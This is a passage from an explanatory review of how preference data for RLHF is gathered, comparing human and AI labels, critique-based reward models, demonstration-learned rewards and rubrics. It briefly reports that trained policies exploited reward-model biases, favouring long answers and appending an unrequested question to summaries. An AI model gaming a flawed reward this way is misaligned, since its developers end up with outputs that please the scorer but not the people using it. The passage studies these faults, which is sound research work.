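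A reward model that writes a critique before giving a score seems to handle mixed data better. Trained on all four categories, it scored 82.7% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench, well above the ordinary reward model trained on the same data. Writing a critique may help the model apply different standards to different requests, but it also started from a different language model that had been trained to reason. It needs more than 100 times as much computation per judgment, which makes it impractical for most reinforcement learning.

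The team then used reinforcement learning to train a policy with each of two ordinary reward models, one English and one multilingual. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, the score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the English reward model but only to 69.8 with the multilingual one, even though the multilingual model had the higher RM-Bench score. The comparison is not entirely fair, because each policy was trained on the prompts that came with its reward model, and the English run was much longer. The English reward model also tends to score long answers higher, which may have helped if the automatic judge does the same.

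The policy improved least on requests for data analysis, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a lack of similar requests in their dataset. None of their three tests has a category for summaries or translation, so the results don't show how the policy changed on those tasks.

### Labels from a language model

A language model can label any mixture of tasks, so there is no need to recruit annotators separately for each one. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), whose title abbreviates "reinforcement learning from AI feedback" as RLAIF, compared a model's labels with people's on Reddit summaries and two kinds of chat, one aimed at helpfulness and the other at avoiding harm.

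The labeller was the largest version of Google's PaLM 2, and the policy was a much smaller version. For each pair, the labeller received instructions and explained which output was better. The team then measured the probability that it would write "1" or "2" as its choice. The order of the outputs affected the result, so they repeated the process with the order reversed and averaged the probabilities. Even the largest model favoured the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so in 56%.

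People then judged the trained policies:

| Measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate against SFT | 73% | 71% |
| Summaries: same, adjusted for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful chat: win rate against SFT | 64% | 63% |
| Chat: replies judged harmless (64% for SFT) | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, people liked the two policies equally on summaries and helpful chat. The team estimated that the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

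However, reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting people's choices. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the AI-trained model was right 74% of the time, compared with 79% for the one trained on human labels. On helpful chat, the gap was eight percentage points. The AI-trained reward models still led to equally good policies. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues had similarly found that a reward model's accuracy barely predicted its usefulness across languages.

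Lee and colleagues also report that PaLM 2 agreed with labellers on 78% of summary pairs, which they describe as good compared with the 73–77% agreement between people in the 2020 project. But they tested PaLM 2 only on pairs where the original labeller was confident, while the human figures include harder pairs. PaLM 2 may therefore have been less reliable than a second person on the same pairs.

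Training on AI labels led to at least one fault seen in earlier work. Several of the resulting policy's summaries ended with "How do I get over this?" although the post did not ask this. OpenAI's 2020 reward models had similarly favoured summaries that ended by asking for advice. The policy trained on human labels sometimes invented details instead, such as the poster's age. A small blind evaluation of 70 examples found no significant difference in quality between the two policies.

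These results come from tasks that a language model can judge fairly well from the text it is given. They may not hold for translation, where models trained with the help of metrics had scored too high on those same metrics, or for answers whose sources the judge cannot see.

### Which pairs to send to people

Combining human and AI labels does not guarantee an improvement. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model for summarisation on both. The policy trained with it beat SFT 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference that could be noise. They suggest that other ways of combining the labels might work better.

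One option is to reserve people for the pairs on which the AI labeller is unreliable. PaLM 2's contradictory verdicts offer a simple way to find these. Suppose its final label is no better than a guess on the 18% of pairs where it favoured the same position twice. Since it was right on 78% of pairs overall, it must have been right on

$$\frac{0.78 - 0.18 \times 0.50}{0.82} \approx 84\%$$

of the rest. If people were right 75% of the time on the contradictory pairs, sending those pairs to them would raise overall accuracy to 82.5%, with less than a fifth of the human labelling. But if people also found them to be toss-ups, the money would buy nothing. A pilot in which two people judge a few hundred of these pairs would show which is closer to the truth.

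This approach would miss pairs on which the AI labeller is consistently wrong. If the labeller always favours longer answers, reversing the order of the answers won't reveal the bias, and collecting more AI labels will only reinforce it. Finding such errors requires human judgments on a random sample of pairs. A 2026 statistical review, also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says the central questions are how closely AI labels match human judgment and how their bias affects training. It mentions recent work that combines many biased AI labels with a few reliable human ones, and sets out when this can recover what people prefer.

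A developer can also divide the labelling between people and AI according to the quality being judged. Constitutional AI, an earlier method from Anthropic, trained a reward model on a mixture of human and AI preferences to make a chatbot both helpful and harmless. The 88% figure for harmless replies suggests that AI labels may suit some qualities better than others.

### Reward models from demonstrations

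Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, train a reward model without any comparisons. They use example outputs written for SFT and look for the reward under which the best policy would be most likely to produce those examples. Leaving out a term that doesn't depend on the reward model, the objective is

$$\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{examples}}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_r \,\|\, \pi_0\big)$$

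where $\pi_r$ is the best policy for the current reward. Training alternates between two steps. It improves the policy under the current reward, then changes the reward to score the examples higher and the policy's own outputs lower. As the policy improves, the reward model has to find subtler differences. Once the policy's outputs match the examples, there is nothing left to learn.

The method beat SFT on Reddit summaries and general chat, with ChatGPT as the judge. Like the Fudan team's work with translated books, it assumes that the human text is better than the model's. For Reddit summaries, this is true only at first. Lee and colleagues found that people preferred the outputs of their trained policies to the Reddit users' summaries about 80% of the time. A reward model that kept learning to favour the users' summaries over such a policy's outputs would make the policy worse. The method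 is therefore better suited to tasks with excellent examples, and it can't replace comparisons once the model writes better than the people who supplied the examples.

### What developers still collect

When a program can check the answer, developers may not need comparisons. In mathematics, they can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, or reward correct answers directly during reinforcement learning. Lambert (2026) gives another example, in which a user wants a poem about a goldfish with every sentence beginning with "g". A model writes one poem with that instruction and another without it, and the first becomes the preferred output. Nobody has to read either poem, but the pair teaches the model only to follow the instruction, not which poem is better.

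Developers increasingly use rubrics for tasks without checkable answers, as in the work on research reports. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the use of rubrics as a later stage of AI feedback, which began with language models choosing between two responses. A short factual question may have one answer that a program can recognise, but a paragraph of French has many good translations and a news article has many good summaries. Translation and summarisation therefore still need human judgments, or an automatic judge that someone has checked against human judgments.

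According to Lambert, besides collecting preferences, developers now pay people mainly to write prompts, which determine what a model practises, and to produce material for tasks at the limit of what models can do. Writing ordinary example answers was a larger part of the work in early projects. In 2025, Wang and colleagues noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists as labellers, despite having access to the strongest models.

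Companies that still buy comparisons usually receive them in weekly batches. They use the first batches to correct the instructions and expect to discard more data from these than from later ones. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never went into a final model. Many newer teams avoid the expense by using AI labels or an existing reward model.

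Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that no open model has been released with all of its human preference data and an account of how it was collected. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent public releases of this kind.
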